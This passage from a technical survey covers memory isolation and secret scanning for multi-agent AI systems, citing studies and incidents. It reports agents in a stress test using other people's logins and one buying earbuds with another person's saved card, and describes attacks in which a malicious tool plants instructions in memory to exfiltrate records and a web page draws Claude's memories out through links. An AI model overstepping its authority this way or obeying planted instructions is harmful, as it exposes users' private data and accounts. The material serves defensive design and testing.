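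### Visibility labels chosen by a model

A system can keep Cam's preference in a private tier only if a person or a program marks it as private. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that uses a language model to do this, so users don't have to label their own memories. The model's instructions list typical public information, such as team meetings, deadlines and organisational announcements, and private information, such as personal preferences, individual schedules, health and finances.

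Ordinary code then enforces the label with a version of Lum and Zhang's owner-or-shared rule in which the owner is a user rather than an agent. AIM applies the rule inside the vector index, so another user's private items are never candidates for retrieval. When removing duplicates, it also compares a new private item only with the same user's private items. Otherwise, a message that an item already existed could reveal that another user had stored the same fact.

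Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 synthetic interactions involving 93 users. The best of five models chose the correct label 96.0% of the time, and the weakest 89.5%. Accuracy gives equal weight to labels that are too strict and too loose, although hiding a public notice is usually less harmful than showing someone's medical details to everyone. If the model labels medical details as public, the index enforces that label as reliably as it would the correct one.

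It is not always obvious whether a memory should be shared. In an example from the test data, a customer asks whether bad weather has delayed a package. The package concerns one person, but the storm is public information that could help other customers. A system could store "a winter storm is delaying deliveries" without mentioning the package, but it would first have to identify which information can be shared.

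AIM also has no scope between one user and all users. A project team's launch date must therefore be either private to the person who mentioned it or visible to everyone, including people outside the team. Any user can add a false public memory, which can mislead everyone else. Johnson and colleagues suggest fact checks and sharing within narrower groups as future improvements.

### The audience rule

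Many conversations involve more than one person but not the whole organisation. *GroupMemBench*, by Yang, Lai and colleagues, points out that real assistants often work in groups and channels, while existing memory systems assume a single user. A label that names only one user also can't distinguish what Bob said privately from what he said in a group.

*Authorization Before Context* takes the people present in a conversation as the unit of access. It concerns a personal agent that serves one owner but also talks to the owner's contacts, alone or in groups. When the agent records a fact, the software labels it with its audience, the set of people who were there. Later, it lets the fact into the text for the model only if everyone now present belonged to that audience:

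V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

V(C) is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and Aud(F) is the audience of fact F. The software takes both from the messaging system's records of who is in each conversation, so neither depends on the fact's content.

Suppose the owner has a private chat with Bob and a group chat with Bob and Alice. The table shows which facts the agent may use in each conversation.

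| Where the agent learned the fact | Owner alone | Owner and Bob | Owner, Bob and Alice | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chat with Bob | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group with Bob and Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the owner tells Bob privately about a job offer, the audience is the owner and Bob. The offer stays out of the group because Alice wasn't part of that conversation. A meeting time agreed in the group may enter the private chat with Bob, since he and the owner already heard it. If the records of who is present are missing or contradictory, the software allows only public items, since anyone might be watching.

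Adding a person to a conversation can therefore only reduce what the agent may use, and removing one can only increase it. Access doesn't depend on the channel, so if the same three people move from a chat app to email, the agent can still use their shared facts. Sharing memory this way is more useful to the agent than keeping a separate store for each conversation, and it doesn't let a private fact reach a new listener.

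The rule also limits how far poisoned memory can spread. If an attacker plants a false item in the group chat, the item can be shared only with the group, even if its text names other recipients. It can still mislead the owner, Bob and Alice.

### Why no forbidden fact got through

The evaluation covered 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to pry, planted content and inconsistent participant records. In all 79, no forbidden fact entered the model's context, and the facts that should have been available were. The software fell back to public items in all 16 scenarios that called for it.

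The zero follows from the rule. Whenever Alice is present and a fact's audience excludes her, the software leaves the fact out. No wording of a request can change that, because no model takes part in the decision. If the participant records and audience labels are correct, and every route to the model applies the rule, a forbidden fact can't get through. The scenarios therefore check whether the software implements the rule correctly, but they don't measure how well it would withstand an attacker who forged the participant records. *Authorization Before Context* makes the same distinction and leaves tests with forged records and outdated labels to future work.

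The comparison in the evaluation is equally artificial. The version without the rule admitted a forbidden fact in all 79 scenarios because the researcher defined that version to include everything, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary systems leak.

The audit did examine how memory reaches the model. The software's three stores (recent messages, long-term summaries and a knowledge graph) all used the same decision about who was present. A direct search of the knowledge graph returned "not found" both when an item didn't exist and when the people present weren't allowed to see it, so the reply didn't reveal whether a secret existed. Using the same reply for both cases makes wrongful refusals harder to notice, which was also a concern with default deny. A log that records why the software refused an item can help the owner find these mistakes without alerting everyone in the conversation.

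### What the audience rule withholds

Strict access rules can stop an agent from using information that everyone in a conversation already knows, even when the software works perfectly. Suppose Bob and Alice each tell the owner separately that the office is moving. The agent now has two items, one restricted to the owner and Bob, the other to the owner and Alice. In a group with all three, it can use neither, even though everyone knows about the move. *Authorization Before Context* accepts this because combining the items would require the software to decide that they state the same fact, and a mistake could reveal something private.

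A new member of a group causes a similar problem. If Dana joins Alice and Bob's group, the agent can't use anything recorded there earlier, because Dana wasn't part of the original audience. This may be right for gossip but is inconvenient for a project plan. A permission graph works better for the plan, since an administrator can give a new colleague access to older work or revoke the access of someone who leaves.

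Summaries are harder to share under the audience rule. A knowledge graph may summarise everything it holds about a person from conversations with different audiences, without recording which conversation each sentence came from. The software can't check such a summary fact by fact, so it shows the summary only to the owner, withholding a harmless job title along with a private medical detail.

Better provenance could recover some of this. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that records how items derive from one another and who may access them, and uses both when retrieving. If a summary kept such a record, the software could restrict its audience to people who were present for all of its sources. A summary based only on the group chat could then be shown to everyone in that chat. But one that combined Bob's private chat with Alice's could still be shown only to the owner, unless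 the software could separate its parts.

### Leaving the decision to a model

This strictness would be unnecessary if a model could judge who should receive each fact in a shared store. PiSAs, the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, tests this ability. In its 265 scenarios, coworkers' agents work together on tasks such as scheduling and hospital discharge. Each piece of information has two labels, one for whether it is appropriate to use in the task and another for who may see it. For example, the task may require knowing that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task can be solved without violating either label.

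The test covered eight models, all with a strong instruction to protect privacy. In the systems with a separate agent for each user and no persistent memory, the share of details that should have stayed hidden from a user but reached that user's agent ranged from 10% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 34% with Kimi K2.5.

Memory made the agents better at their tasks but worse at protecting private information. In one version, every agent had a private store and could also read and write a shared store with no access rules, so the model had to decide what to put in each. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of 36 scenarios, with agents that messaged one another directly. Under the strongest privacy instruction, the agents gathered 64% of the necessary information with memory, up from 50% without it. They also exposed 36% of hidden details to the wrong user, up from 15%, almost entirely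 through the shared store. With memory and no privacy instruction, they exposed 50%.

These results support sharing memory under rules, because shared memory helped the agents find what they needed, but the model could not be trusted to decide what to put in it. However, the scenarios are synthetic and the memory lasted for only a single run, so the percentages don't predict leaks in a real company.

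People also disagree about who should see what. Human annotators who reviewed a sample of the PiSAs scenarios agreed with the benchmark's labels on who may see an item in 81% of cases. This disagreement is a problem for any system, including AIM, that has to infer permission from the content of a memory. The audience rule avoids the problem by basing permission on who was present, but being present doesn't make every later use of a fact appropriate. Alice might mention an illness in a group chat and still not want the agent to bring it up there during a discussion of promotions. Contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting in which it was shared, addresses such cases.

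### Refusing when unsure

The most careful form of sharing is much like default deny. The audience rule allows only public items when the viewers are unknown, withholds summaries that can't be traced, and assigns no audience when the source conversation's membership is unclear. *Collaborative Memory* likewise requires a recorded permission for every agent and resource behind a shared item. Both deny access when information is missing, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

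These access rules differ from default deny mainly in how they grant access. Under default deny, an administrator or developer decides which stores an agent may read. Under the audience rule, taking part in a conversation grants access to the facts recorded there, so a company doesn't need to write a rule for every pair of agents. A company could use both, keeping its payroll agent's store closed to all other agents and applying the audience rule to what its assistants learn in meetings. AIM is further from default deny because its model must label every item either public or private. It would come closer if the model could also label items "unsure" and the software treated those items as private.

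## Do memory boundaries hold in running systems?

Default deny and the sharing rules work only if the software applies them every time an agent reads memory. This is difficult because most memory services let agents reach the same items in several ways. An agent may search by meaning, fetch an item by its identifier, list recent items, or receive items that the software adds to its context automatically. If programmers write the check separately for each of these, they may forget one. Even when the software always applies the rules, an agent that is allowed to read an item can still pass it to someone who is not.

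### Searching for other agents' secrets

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026) tested two of these routes in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. The researchers set up one organisation with four groups of six agents. In each group, one agent stored two secrets, one for the whole group and one only for itself. Each secret carried a unique marker so the researchers could recognise it wherever it appeared.

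All 24 agents then searched for all 8 secrets, for 192 searches in total. The rules permitted 28 of these: each of the four group secrets had six permitted readers, and each of the four private secrets had one. The other 164 searches should not have returned the secret, but 72 (44%) did. Search also failed to find the secret in 4 of the 28 permitted searches.

The searches used an organisation-wide key, and each request named the agent's group as a filter. The result shows that the filter was unreliable, but not that an agent with its own key would have received the same items. In a separate test with 40 facts, agents from other groups made 80 searches and found none of the facts. The filter may have worked for some queries and not others, or its reliability may have depended on what else was in the store.

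An agent that knows an item's identifier can skip the search and request the item directly. With the organisation's key, such lookups returned the secret in all 164 forbidden cases, but these weren't violations because that key can read everything in the organisation by design. The researchers therefore tested keys tied to individual agents. One agent had permission to read only its own group's memory but fetched an item from another group. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the lookup code checked only that the item belonged to the same organisation. Any agent in the organisation that learned an item's identifier could therefore read the item, whatever its scope.

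The service's operator fixed this the next day. In a re-test, agents without permission to read other groups' memory succeeded in 0 of 36 attempts. Agents with that permission succeeded in all 36 of theirs, and all 12 reads within an agent's own group also worked. These successful reads show that the service was still working when it blocked the forbidden ones.

The re-test covered lookups but not search. It included only 36 forbidden attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 9.6%. The researchers built both the service and the test. They used a single organisation, so they couldn't check whether one company's agents could read another's memory.

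### Routes without a check

A team can also filter most routes to stored memory and overlook one. In May 2026, agentmemory, an open-source memory system for coding agents, added a setting, off by default, that keeps agents' memories apart. According to the release notes, the setting would filter "every recall path", but the four paths listed did not include mem::search, a shared search function. A later bug report showed that this function lacked the agent filter, according to *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026).

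agentmemory also failed the tests in Flynt's benchmark for keeping users and projects apart. Flynt ran each product in its standard configuration, so these failures may partly reflect agentmemory's default of sharing. Flynt also built Tenure, the only one of the 13 systems to pass every test.

The benchmark scores the items a system retrieves rather than the model's final answer, which makes leaks easier to see. In the tests that required a search, agentmemory found 97% of the relevant items on average, but only 17% of what it returned was relevant. A model can often pick the right item out of such a mixture, and its answer then looks fine even if another user's data was in its context.

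In Zupper's OpenClaw setup, automatic recall bypassed the tool permissions. Echo reports that an agent with every memory tool denied still had 16 memories from other agents in its context.

OpenClaw has since addressed the problem in *v2026.8.1* (2026), whose release notes list fixes that isolate the plugin's memories by agent and enforce tool permissions during automatic recall. The release also retired the search system that Zupper had adopted after the leak. On eligible personal installations, it turned on recall across each agent's private conversations by default. An upgrade can close one route to stored memories while changing others, so an operator can't assume that an earlier test still applies.

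This kind of mistake would be less likely if a single limit covered several routes to memory. In a worked example from ethical.institute, each agent has a maximum read scope that governs both automatic recall and the memory search tool, so the developer has one setting to get right instead of two.

A route with a filter can still leak memory. Weaviate, which makes a vector database, requires a user identifier when software writes certain kinds of memory but makes it optional in searches, so a search that omits it isn't limited to one user. Mem0's change log records a fault in which special characters in an identifier could act as wildcards and widen the filter that separates tenants. AWS advises developers to filter every search by user identifier before ranking results by similarity, and to do both in the same operation.

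The database can also enforce the rule, so that a programmer who forgets a filter doesn't expose other users' items. Elastic, which makes the Elasticsearch search engine, built an agent memory this way and reports no leaks between tenants over 168 questions. On average, the ten items returned included 89% of the relevant ones. Elastic was testing its own design, but the result suggests that strict separation need not ruin retrieval.

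### Testing with markers

Operators can test their own systems for such faults by planting a unique marker in one agent's store and trying to read it while acting as another agent.

1. List every route to the store. This includes search functions, lookups, exports, automatic recall, summaries and any screen on which people review memory.
2. Plant the marker in an ordinary sentence, such as "The Kestrel office keeps its spare projector in locker 49207." The sentence gives a search by meaning something to match, and the number makes the item easy to recognise. A different number for each store and scope shows where a leaked item came from.
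3. Read the marker as its owner through each route. If the owner can't find it, another agent's failure to find it proves nothing.
4. Repeat the attempts as another agent, using that agent's own key. An administrator's key may have permission to read everything, as the organisation's key did in the MemClaw test.
5. Inspect what the software retrieved and what reached the model, since the model may not mention the marker in its reply.
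6. Run the test again after every upgrade or change of permissions.

The table shows what the second agent could try on each route.

| Route | What to try | Fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | Ask about the projector in several ways, with and without filters | MemClaw's unreliable group filter |
| Other search functions | Run the same search through each function | agentmemory's missing agent filter |
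| Lookup | Request the item by its identifier | MemClaw's check of the organisation alone |
| Automatic recall | Deny the memory tools, then chat about the projector | OpenClaw's plugin running outside tool permissions |
| Any filtered route | Use an identifier that contains a wildcard | The filter that Mem0 fixed |
| Summaries and exports | Look for the locker number | A derived copy with a wider scope than the original |

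Access checks are ordinary code, so a missing check usually shows up every time someone tries that route. Testing more routes is therefore more useful than repeating the same lookup. Search tests need more repetition because results vary with the wording of the query and the other items in the store.

After rebuilding the household's memory system, Zupper ran a simpler test in which the finance agent requested health data and got an empty list, as it should have. An empty list could also mean that there was no health data, which is why the owner needs to read the marker first. However, Zupper's test also showed which pools the finance agent could read, and health wasn't among them.

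A skipped test can also look like a success. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) proposed a common format for agent memory and ran 16 tests on each of five storage systems. Of the 80 tests, 68 passed, 12 were skipped and none failed. But two of the skipped tests were for filtering by user, on Letta and Cognee, which had no separate user field for this filter. A developer who relied on the filter would have had no separation between users on those two systems. The software's screen for reviewing memories also used one access token for everyone and had no separate permissions for each agent's memory.

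If a marker turns up in the wrong place, records of each item's origin can help explain how it got there. When the researchers traced 50 chains of four linked items back to their starting points, MemClaw identified the correct writer at every step. Echo calls the lack of such tracing the hardest unsolved problem in Zupper's system, since an agent may act on a bad item a week after another agent wrote it.

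### What leaks when isolation works

An agent that passes every marker test can still give away its own user's information. Cam's agent has to read Cam's memory, and it sends some of what it reads to outside services, such as the restaurant search that received "no shellfish". In *Isolated but Exposed* (July 2026), Gao and colleagues measured how much a malicious tool could collect from an agent this way.

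The researchers filled an agent's long-term memory with 200 records from a medical dataset. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and retrieved three records at a time. For the "unlimited" condition, they used 200 triggers, meaning user requests that led the agent to use the malicious tool.

| Condition | Share of records extracted |
|---|---|
| Unlimited triggers | 80.0% |
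| 20 triggers, with each conversation continuing afterwards | 47.0% |
| 1 trigger, with the conversation continuing afterwards | 14.0% |
| 1 trigger, then 200 routine requests in new sessions | 76.5% |

In these tests, the tool received the records from an agent that was authorized to read them, and no user's agent read another user's memory. Neither a partitioned store nor an ownership filter would therefore have stopped the transfer.

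The last row shows how persistent memory can make the problem worse. A single use of the tool planted instructions in long-term memory, and the leak resumed in later sessions even though the user never asked for the tool again. This is memory poisoning within one user's store. The routine requests resembled the planted item, which helped the agent retrieve it. When the requests had little in common with the planted item, the tool still collected 42.0% of the records.

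With unlimited triggers, the rates ranged from 69.0% to 80.0% across three models. They rose with the number of records the agent retrieved at each step, from about 60% with two records to 90.5% with six. Retrieving fewer records therefore lowers the rate, but the agent may miss something it needs.

Gao and colleagues also tested two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 for memory. The tests used no real users' data. With unlimited triggers, the tool extracted 53.0% of records on Dify and 60.5% on Coze. With one trigger followed by new sessions, it extracted 34.0% on Dify and 29.5% on Coze.

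Two defences that relied on language models only partly prevented extraction. Telling the agent not to transmit private data reduced extraction from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having another model screen the tool's responses instead reduced it to 54.0%. The researchers had optimised their attack to get past safety instructions, which probably explains much of the remaining extraction.

These percentages describe a demanding test with a small store. A larger store would probably lose a smaller share of its records to the same number of triggers, and newer models may resist the attack better. The attack also requires the agent to have access to a malicious tool. Checking a tool before installing it may not be enough, because its developer can later change its behavior on their own server. If the agent sends the tool a login token that identifies the user, the developer can link the stolen records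 to a named person.

### Claude's memory and the web

An agent that browses the web can leak memories without a malicious tool. On July 9, 2026, Paul (2026) reported in *The Memory Heist* that Claude had sent Paul's name, employer and home town to a website Paul controlled. Nothing in the visible conversation showed this. Paul considered the memory system itself secure, and the information left through Claude's web browsing.

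The demonstration used the ordinary Claude chat assistant, with no code execution or special settings. It was one researcher's test on personal data, so it shows the leak was possible but not how often an attacker would succeed. Little data leaked, but it included a home town, which is a common answer to security questions.

Anthropic already limited which web addresses Claude could open, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Claude could open an address only if the user had supplied it, a web search had returned it, or it appeared as a link on a page Claude had already opened. The data left because Claude was allowed to follow links on opened pages.

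Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reports that Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally and paid no bounty. Anthropic then removed the exception, so Claude can no longer open a link just because it appears on a page Claude has fetched. This makes browsing less convenient, since many useful pages are reachable mainly through links on other pages.

Willison explains that the original restriction was useful despite the flaw, because ordinary code enforced it and text on a website couldn't persuade Claude to ignore it. But the rule included an exception for links, and the code enforced the rule as written.

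### Limits on tools and outbound connections

Isolation controls which agents can read an item, but not what an authorised agent then sends elsewhere. Preventing the leaks found by Gao and colleagues and by Paul therefore requires separate limits on what agents pass to tools and where they can connect.

Gao and colleagues recommend extending isolation to tools. Under this form of least privilege, a system would classify memory items by sensitivity and give each tool access only to the items its job requires. For example, Cam's restaurant tool could receive food preferences and the weather tool could receive a city, but neither could receive Cam's passport number. A malicious weather tool might still collect the cities in Cam's memory, but not Cam's medical records.

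The audience rule could do something similar by counting the tool's operator as one of the people present. But Cam told the trip planner about the shellfish in private, so the rule would withhold that fact from the restaurant search, where Cam needs it. Permissions for tools have to depend on the task as well as on who originally heard the information.

To enforce such permissions, the software must track information after the agent retrieves it. *Governed Shared Memory* describes two systems that do this. CaMeL tags each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks these tags when the agent calls a tool. Fides labels information by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and enforces these labels deterministically.

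Information becomes difficult to track once a model rewrites it. If Cam's memory mentions diabetes and the model sends a restaurant a request for low-sugar meals, a check for the word "diabetes" will miss the request. A stricter system could treat everything the model writes after reading a health record as health information. This would catch the rewording, but it could also block harmless requests later in the same task.

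Limits on outbound connections help when a check on the content fails. An operator can block all destinations by default and approve only those the agent needs, which stops it from sending data to an unknown website. But the agent can still send data to approved services, and some of them may pass it on to outsiders. In May 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic's account of its sandboxing, which restricts what an agent's programs can reach, described a way out that the company had missed, through the address of its own file service. Operators therefore need to consider who can receive data through each approved service, as well as whether they trust the company that runs it.

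Both limits also leave the sensitive items in the store. A block on outbound connections can work regardless of what an item contains, but a tool's permissions depend on correct labels. For example, a rule that keeps medical records from a weather tool will not protect a diagnosis that the system has labelled as a travel note.

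## The case for scanning stored memory, and how a scanner works

A password that an agent never stored can't leak from its memory, whichever boundary fails. That is the main argument for scanning memory and removing secrets and personal data from it. If a scanner had kept the secrets out of MemClaw's store, for example, the service's unreliable group filter would have exposed only ordinary notes.

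Access rules also stop working once data leaves the software that applies them. Someone who copies a laptop's disk or an old backup can read the memory files directly. Encrypting the disk helps if a thief takes the laptop, but not if a malicious program runs under the owner's account, because that program can open any file the owner can.

### What coding agents leave on a computer

*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes what such a program could find. Kramer works for the security firm SpecterOps, which published the Blacklight toolkit in August 2026. The toolkit locates the files that four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI) keep on a user's computer.

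| Files | What they may contain | Could a scanner clean them? |
|---|---|---|
| Login files | Access tokens, refresh tokens, account details | No, the agent needs them to log in |
| Settings | API keys, cloud credentials, trusted folders | Only if the keys move somewhere else |
| Session transcripts | Credentials from prompts and commands, internal addresses | Yes |
| Session indexes and project records | Project names, recent activity, plans | Hardly, since little of this looks like a secret |

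A stolen access token may let an attacker act as the user, and a refresh token may keep that access going after the first token expires. Scanning doesn't protect the login files that hold these tokens, which need tight permissions and monitoring. It could help most with the transcripts, where a password may remain long after the job that needed it.

Kramer considers local agent data easier to read than most other credentials on a computer, including browser credentials. The article lists what the files can hold but doesn't count how many computers hold working keys. It also shows that attackers can use scanners. Blacklight ranks transcripts so that its user can pass the most promising ones to TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner. If the computer's owner runs TruffleHog first, they can find the same keys and replace them.

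### When an agent uses someone else's login

Stored credentials can cause harm without any attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a simulated world in which 99 people have accounts for shopping, email and other apps. The researchers put 763 past logins from all 99 people into one shared store. In their main setup, the agent received the five notes that best matched its task. For 84.7% of the apps it needed, those notes included another person's login. Across 54 variations of the store and the search, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user removed the exposure.

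The models seldom used another person's login when they received the five notes in their original wording. DeepSeek's model did so in at most 3 of 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. When DeepSeek's model received only the top note, worded as the user's own record, it did so in 34 to 36 of the 60 tasks.

In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with someone else's working login and presented it as the user's. Each of seven models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of them. In one related run, DeepSeek's model bought earbuds with another person's saved card, even though a tag on the login named its owner. The purchase passed all nine of the task's official tests.

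Naming the owner within the note worked much better than a tag at the end. In paired runs, misuse fell from 92 of 305 to 1. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials helped less, reducing Sonnet's misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 25. Naming the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back.

Because So and colleagues made their stress test deliberately risky, its rates don't predict everyday use. They also didn't test a scanner. They recommend separate stores for each user, with owner names as a second layer of protection. But their results show what an agent can do with a stored login if separation fails. When no logins were stored, no agent entered another person's account in 500 runs.

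### When to scan

The best time to scan an item is before the system saves it. After that, the system may summarise it, embed it and back it up, and cleaning the original doesn't change those copies. A pattern-matching scanner also has to run before the embedding step, because it can't recognise a card number in an embedding, which is a list of numbers.

Many systems filter only what the user sees. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns that sensitive data can still leak through memory writes, messages between agents and logs. By default, Amazon's own AgentCore filters personal data out of the long-term records it extracts, but keeps the original conversation in short-term memory. A company that is not allowed to store personal data in any form therefore also has to filter conversations before they are written to short-term memory.

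A sweep scans what is already in the store. Truffle Security says its scanner, *TruffleHog*, can search files and folders, cloud storage and Elasticsearch servers, among other places. Sweeps need to be repeated because providers introduce new kinds of key, and strings that weren't secret can become so, as Google's Maps keys did.

The last chance to scan a memory is at retrieval, and Microsoft recommends checking each one again for sensitive or malicious content before the model reads it. This check can catch an item that entered by an unscanned route or was stored before the scanner had a pattern for it. It protects the conversation but leaves the item on disk, so an alert at retrieval should also trigger a cleanup of the store.

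### Recognising a value by its form

The simplest detector looks for a fixed prefix and length. An AWS access key ID, for example, can start with "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A scanner can find it with this regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern:

`AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}`

Such patterns work well when the provider has designed its keys for them. GitHub's older tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters, the same format as the hashes that identify versions of code. In 2021 it gave each type of token a prefix, such as "ghp_" for personal access tokens. It chose the underscore because the common Base64 encoding doesn't use that character, so data encoded that way can't contain the prefix. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut false positives to 0.5%.

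GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular providers. It has separate patterns for secrets with no single provider, such as database addresses that contain a password and private keys, which begin with a standard header line.

Card numbers have no such prefix, and scanners differ even on their length. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* gives 12 to 19 digits for Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data. Microsoft's *Credit card number* gives 14 to 19 for Purview, the company's compliance product. The pattern also has to allow for spaces typed between the digits, as in cloakrs, a small open-source library.

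A checksum can rule out many accidental matches. It is a value calculated from the rest of a number or key, originally to catch typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn check:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

One in ten random numbers passes the Luhn check, so it removes most accidental matches but far from all. The checksum in GitHub tokens is much stricter, and the code of keyhog, another scanner, shows how to test it offline. A token has "ghp_", then 30 random characters, then 6 characters that encode a checksum of those 30. Each character is one of 62 letters and digits, so a random string of the right shape has a 1 in 62⁶ chance of passing, or about 1 in 57 billion.

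For keys without a recognisable format, scanners can measure how evenly a string spreads its characters. Random keys tend to use many different characters about equally often. Shannon entropy expresses this in bits per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string of 20 identical letters scores 0, and one with 20 different characters scores 4.32. In AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, a dummy key ID with 20 characters, A appears three times, four other letters appear twice and nine characters appear once. Its entropy is 3.68 bits.

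Entropy alone is a poor detector. The name "Maria Lopez" scores 3.28 bits, because most of its letters differ too. Truffle Security uses entropy as an optional filter for unconfirmed matches from other detectors, and suggests starting with a threshold of 3.0.

### Using the surrounding text

Some personal data has the same format as many other things. US passport and social security numbers both have nine digits, and a US bank account number can too. Presidio therefore looks for context words. If "passport" appears near the number, it is more likely to be a passport number.

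According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, each recogniser returns a type of data, its start and end positions in the text, and a score. In a sample from *Customizing Presidio Analyzer*, a simple number recogniser finds "510" in a street address and gives it a score of 0.5. A separate component can then raise the score if neighbouring words match the recogniser's list. It compares dictionary forms, so "passports" matches "passport", but by default it can't match a phrase of several words.

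Names have no fixed form, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels people, places and similar items. Developers can choose the model or combine several. Microsoft warns that recognisers both miss real items and flag harmless ones, and advises developers to test each recogniser on representative data. For agent memory, this data includes clipped notes and summaries as well as full sentences.

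A language model can also act as a classifier, reading the whole note and flagging what is sensitive. This suits passwords because they can follow any pattern. GitHub uses its Copilot AI to find passwords, and regular expressions to find everything else. The drawback is that the model has to read the text the scanner is meant to protect. If another company hosts the model, every note goes to that company, including those with secrets.

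A classifier also can't supply a fact that is missing from the text. When So and colleagues gave a language model a list of users and asked it to work out who owned each unlabelled login, it correctly identified the owners of 69% of the logins, but none of those whose usernames were phone numbers. A filter based on its answers stopped the misuse, but left 44 to 48 of 60 tasks with no memory because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people.

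### Checking whether a key still works

A scanner can try to log in with a key it has found. Truffle Security's *Choose your adventure* says TruffleHog recognises more than 800 types of secret and can test each type. For more than 50 of the most commonly leaked types, it can also find out who created the key and what the key gives access to.

The test must not change anything or cost the owner money. In *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, Leon gives the example of Doppler, a secrets manager from which TruffleHog requests only basic profile information. For an AWS key, TruffleHog queries AWS for the identity the key belongs to.

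To interpret the reply, the scanner needs some knowledge of each provider. Zenscrape, a web service, may reply that the account has made too many requests, which means the key works. Braintree, a payments company, almost always reports success, so the scanner has to check the contents of the reply. If a provider's server is down, the failed test doesn't show whether the key works. Truffle Security therefore uses three results: "verified" for a working key, "unverified" for one it hasn't confirmed, and "unknown" when an error interrupted the test.

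GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) describes validity checks as a way to show whether a leaked credential is active and still exploitable. This helps people decide what to fix first. A key verified as active needs replacing at its provider, because removing it from memory doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it. The scanner should keep unverified keys out of memory too. An unverified key may be waiting for activation, or the scanner may have misread its format and tested it with the wrong provider. A test with the wrong provider also gives the key to a company that had no reason to see it.

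### One note through the scanner

Suppose an agent is about to save this invented note:

> Maria Lopez set up the deploy account with AWS key AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE. Charge hosting to her card, 4111 1111 1111 1111.

The card number is a standard one for testing payment systems. The Luhn check doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, giving 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

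| Detector | Maria Lopez | AWS key ID | Card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and length | No match | "AKIA" and 16 more characters | 16 digits with spaces |
| Checksum | None | None | Passes, with a sum of 30 |
| Entropy, in bits per character | 3.28 | 3.68 | 0.34 without spaces |
| Context words | None | "key" | "card" |
| Named-entity recognition | Person | No label | No label |
| Language-model classifier | Personal data | Credential | Payment data |
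| Live check | Doesn't apply | Can't run on the ID alone | Doesn't apply |

The rows for named-entity recognition and the classifier show what a good model should report; a weaker one might miss the name. The other rows follow from fixed rules. No single form-based detector catches everything here. For example, an entropy threshold of 3.0 would flag the name and the key but miss the card number, which is almost all 1s.

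The live check can't run because an AWS access key has two parts, and the note contains only the ID, which works like a username. The scanner should still flag the ID because a thief could use it to find out which account to try, and the other part may be in the next note.

Purview is designed not to flag reserved test card numbers, such as 4111 1111 1111 1111. This prevents false alarms, but someone who tests Purview with that number may wrongly conclude that it is broken.

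To redact the note, the software takes the start and end of each match and puts a placeholder there. It works from the end of the text backwards, so that the earlier positions stay correct:

> [PERSON] set up the deploy account with AWS key [AWS_KEY_ID]. Charge hosting to her card, [CARD_NUMBER].

The agent can still learn that the deploy account uses an AWS key and that hosting is paid for by card. It can no longer find out whom to ask about either, which is a loss if Maria Lopez is the colleague who runs the account.

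### Choosing a response

Agent Memory Guard, a program from the security nonprofit OWASP, sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write. Redaction is one of its four responses.

| Response | What happens to the note |
|---|---|
| Allow | The system stores it as written |
| Redact | The system stores it with placeholders |
| Quarantine | The system sets it aside, out of normal use, for inspection |
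| Block | The write fails and nothing enters memory |

The operator writes rules that link each kind of finding to a response. In OWASP's sample policy, the program redacts sensitive data, quarantines items of unusual size, and blocks both text that looks like planted instructions and changes to protected fields. It also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of fields that should never change, such as the user's identity, so it can detect changes made by another route. Snapshots let the operator restore the store to an earlier state, but restoring one taken before a cleanup would bring back the removed secrets.

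The sample policy allows anything that no rule catches, which is the reverse of default deny. A scanner can hardly work otherwise, because most notes are harmless and nobody could approve each one. But whatever the detectors miss goes into memory as if it were safe.

OWASP's introductory example also shows that some detectors check only a token's form. It redacts a made-up GitHub token, "ghp_" followed by 36 letter As, that would almost certainly fail a test of GitHub's checksum. The looser test seems preferable for memory. Redacting a fake token does the agent almost no harm, while a checksum test could miss a mistyped copy of a real token that may need only one correction to work.

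AWS recommends masking most personal data but blocking credentials and private keys, for which it considers masking insufficient. When a detector recognises only part of a secret, blocking keeps the whole secret out of the store, while masking would leave the rest in. Blocking works best when the agent writes the note and can try again without the secret. If software extracts memories automatically after a conversation, a blocked item may be lost, along with the useful facts in it.

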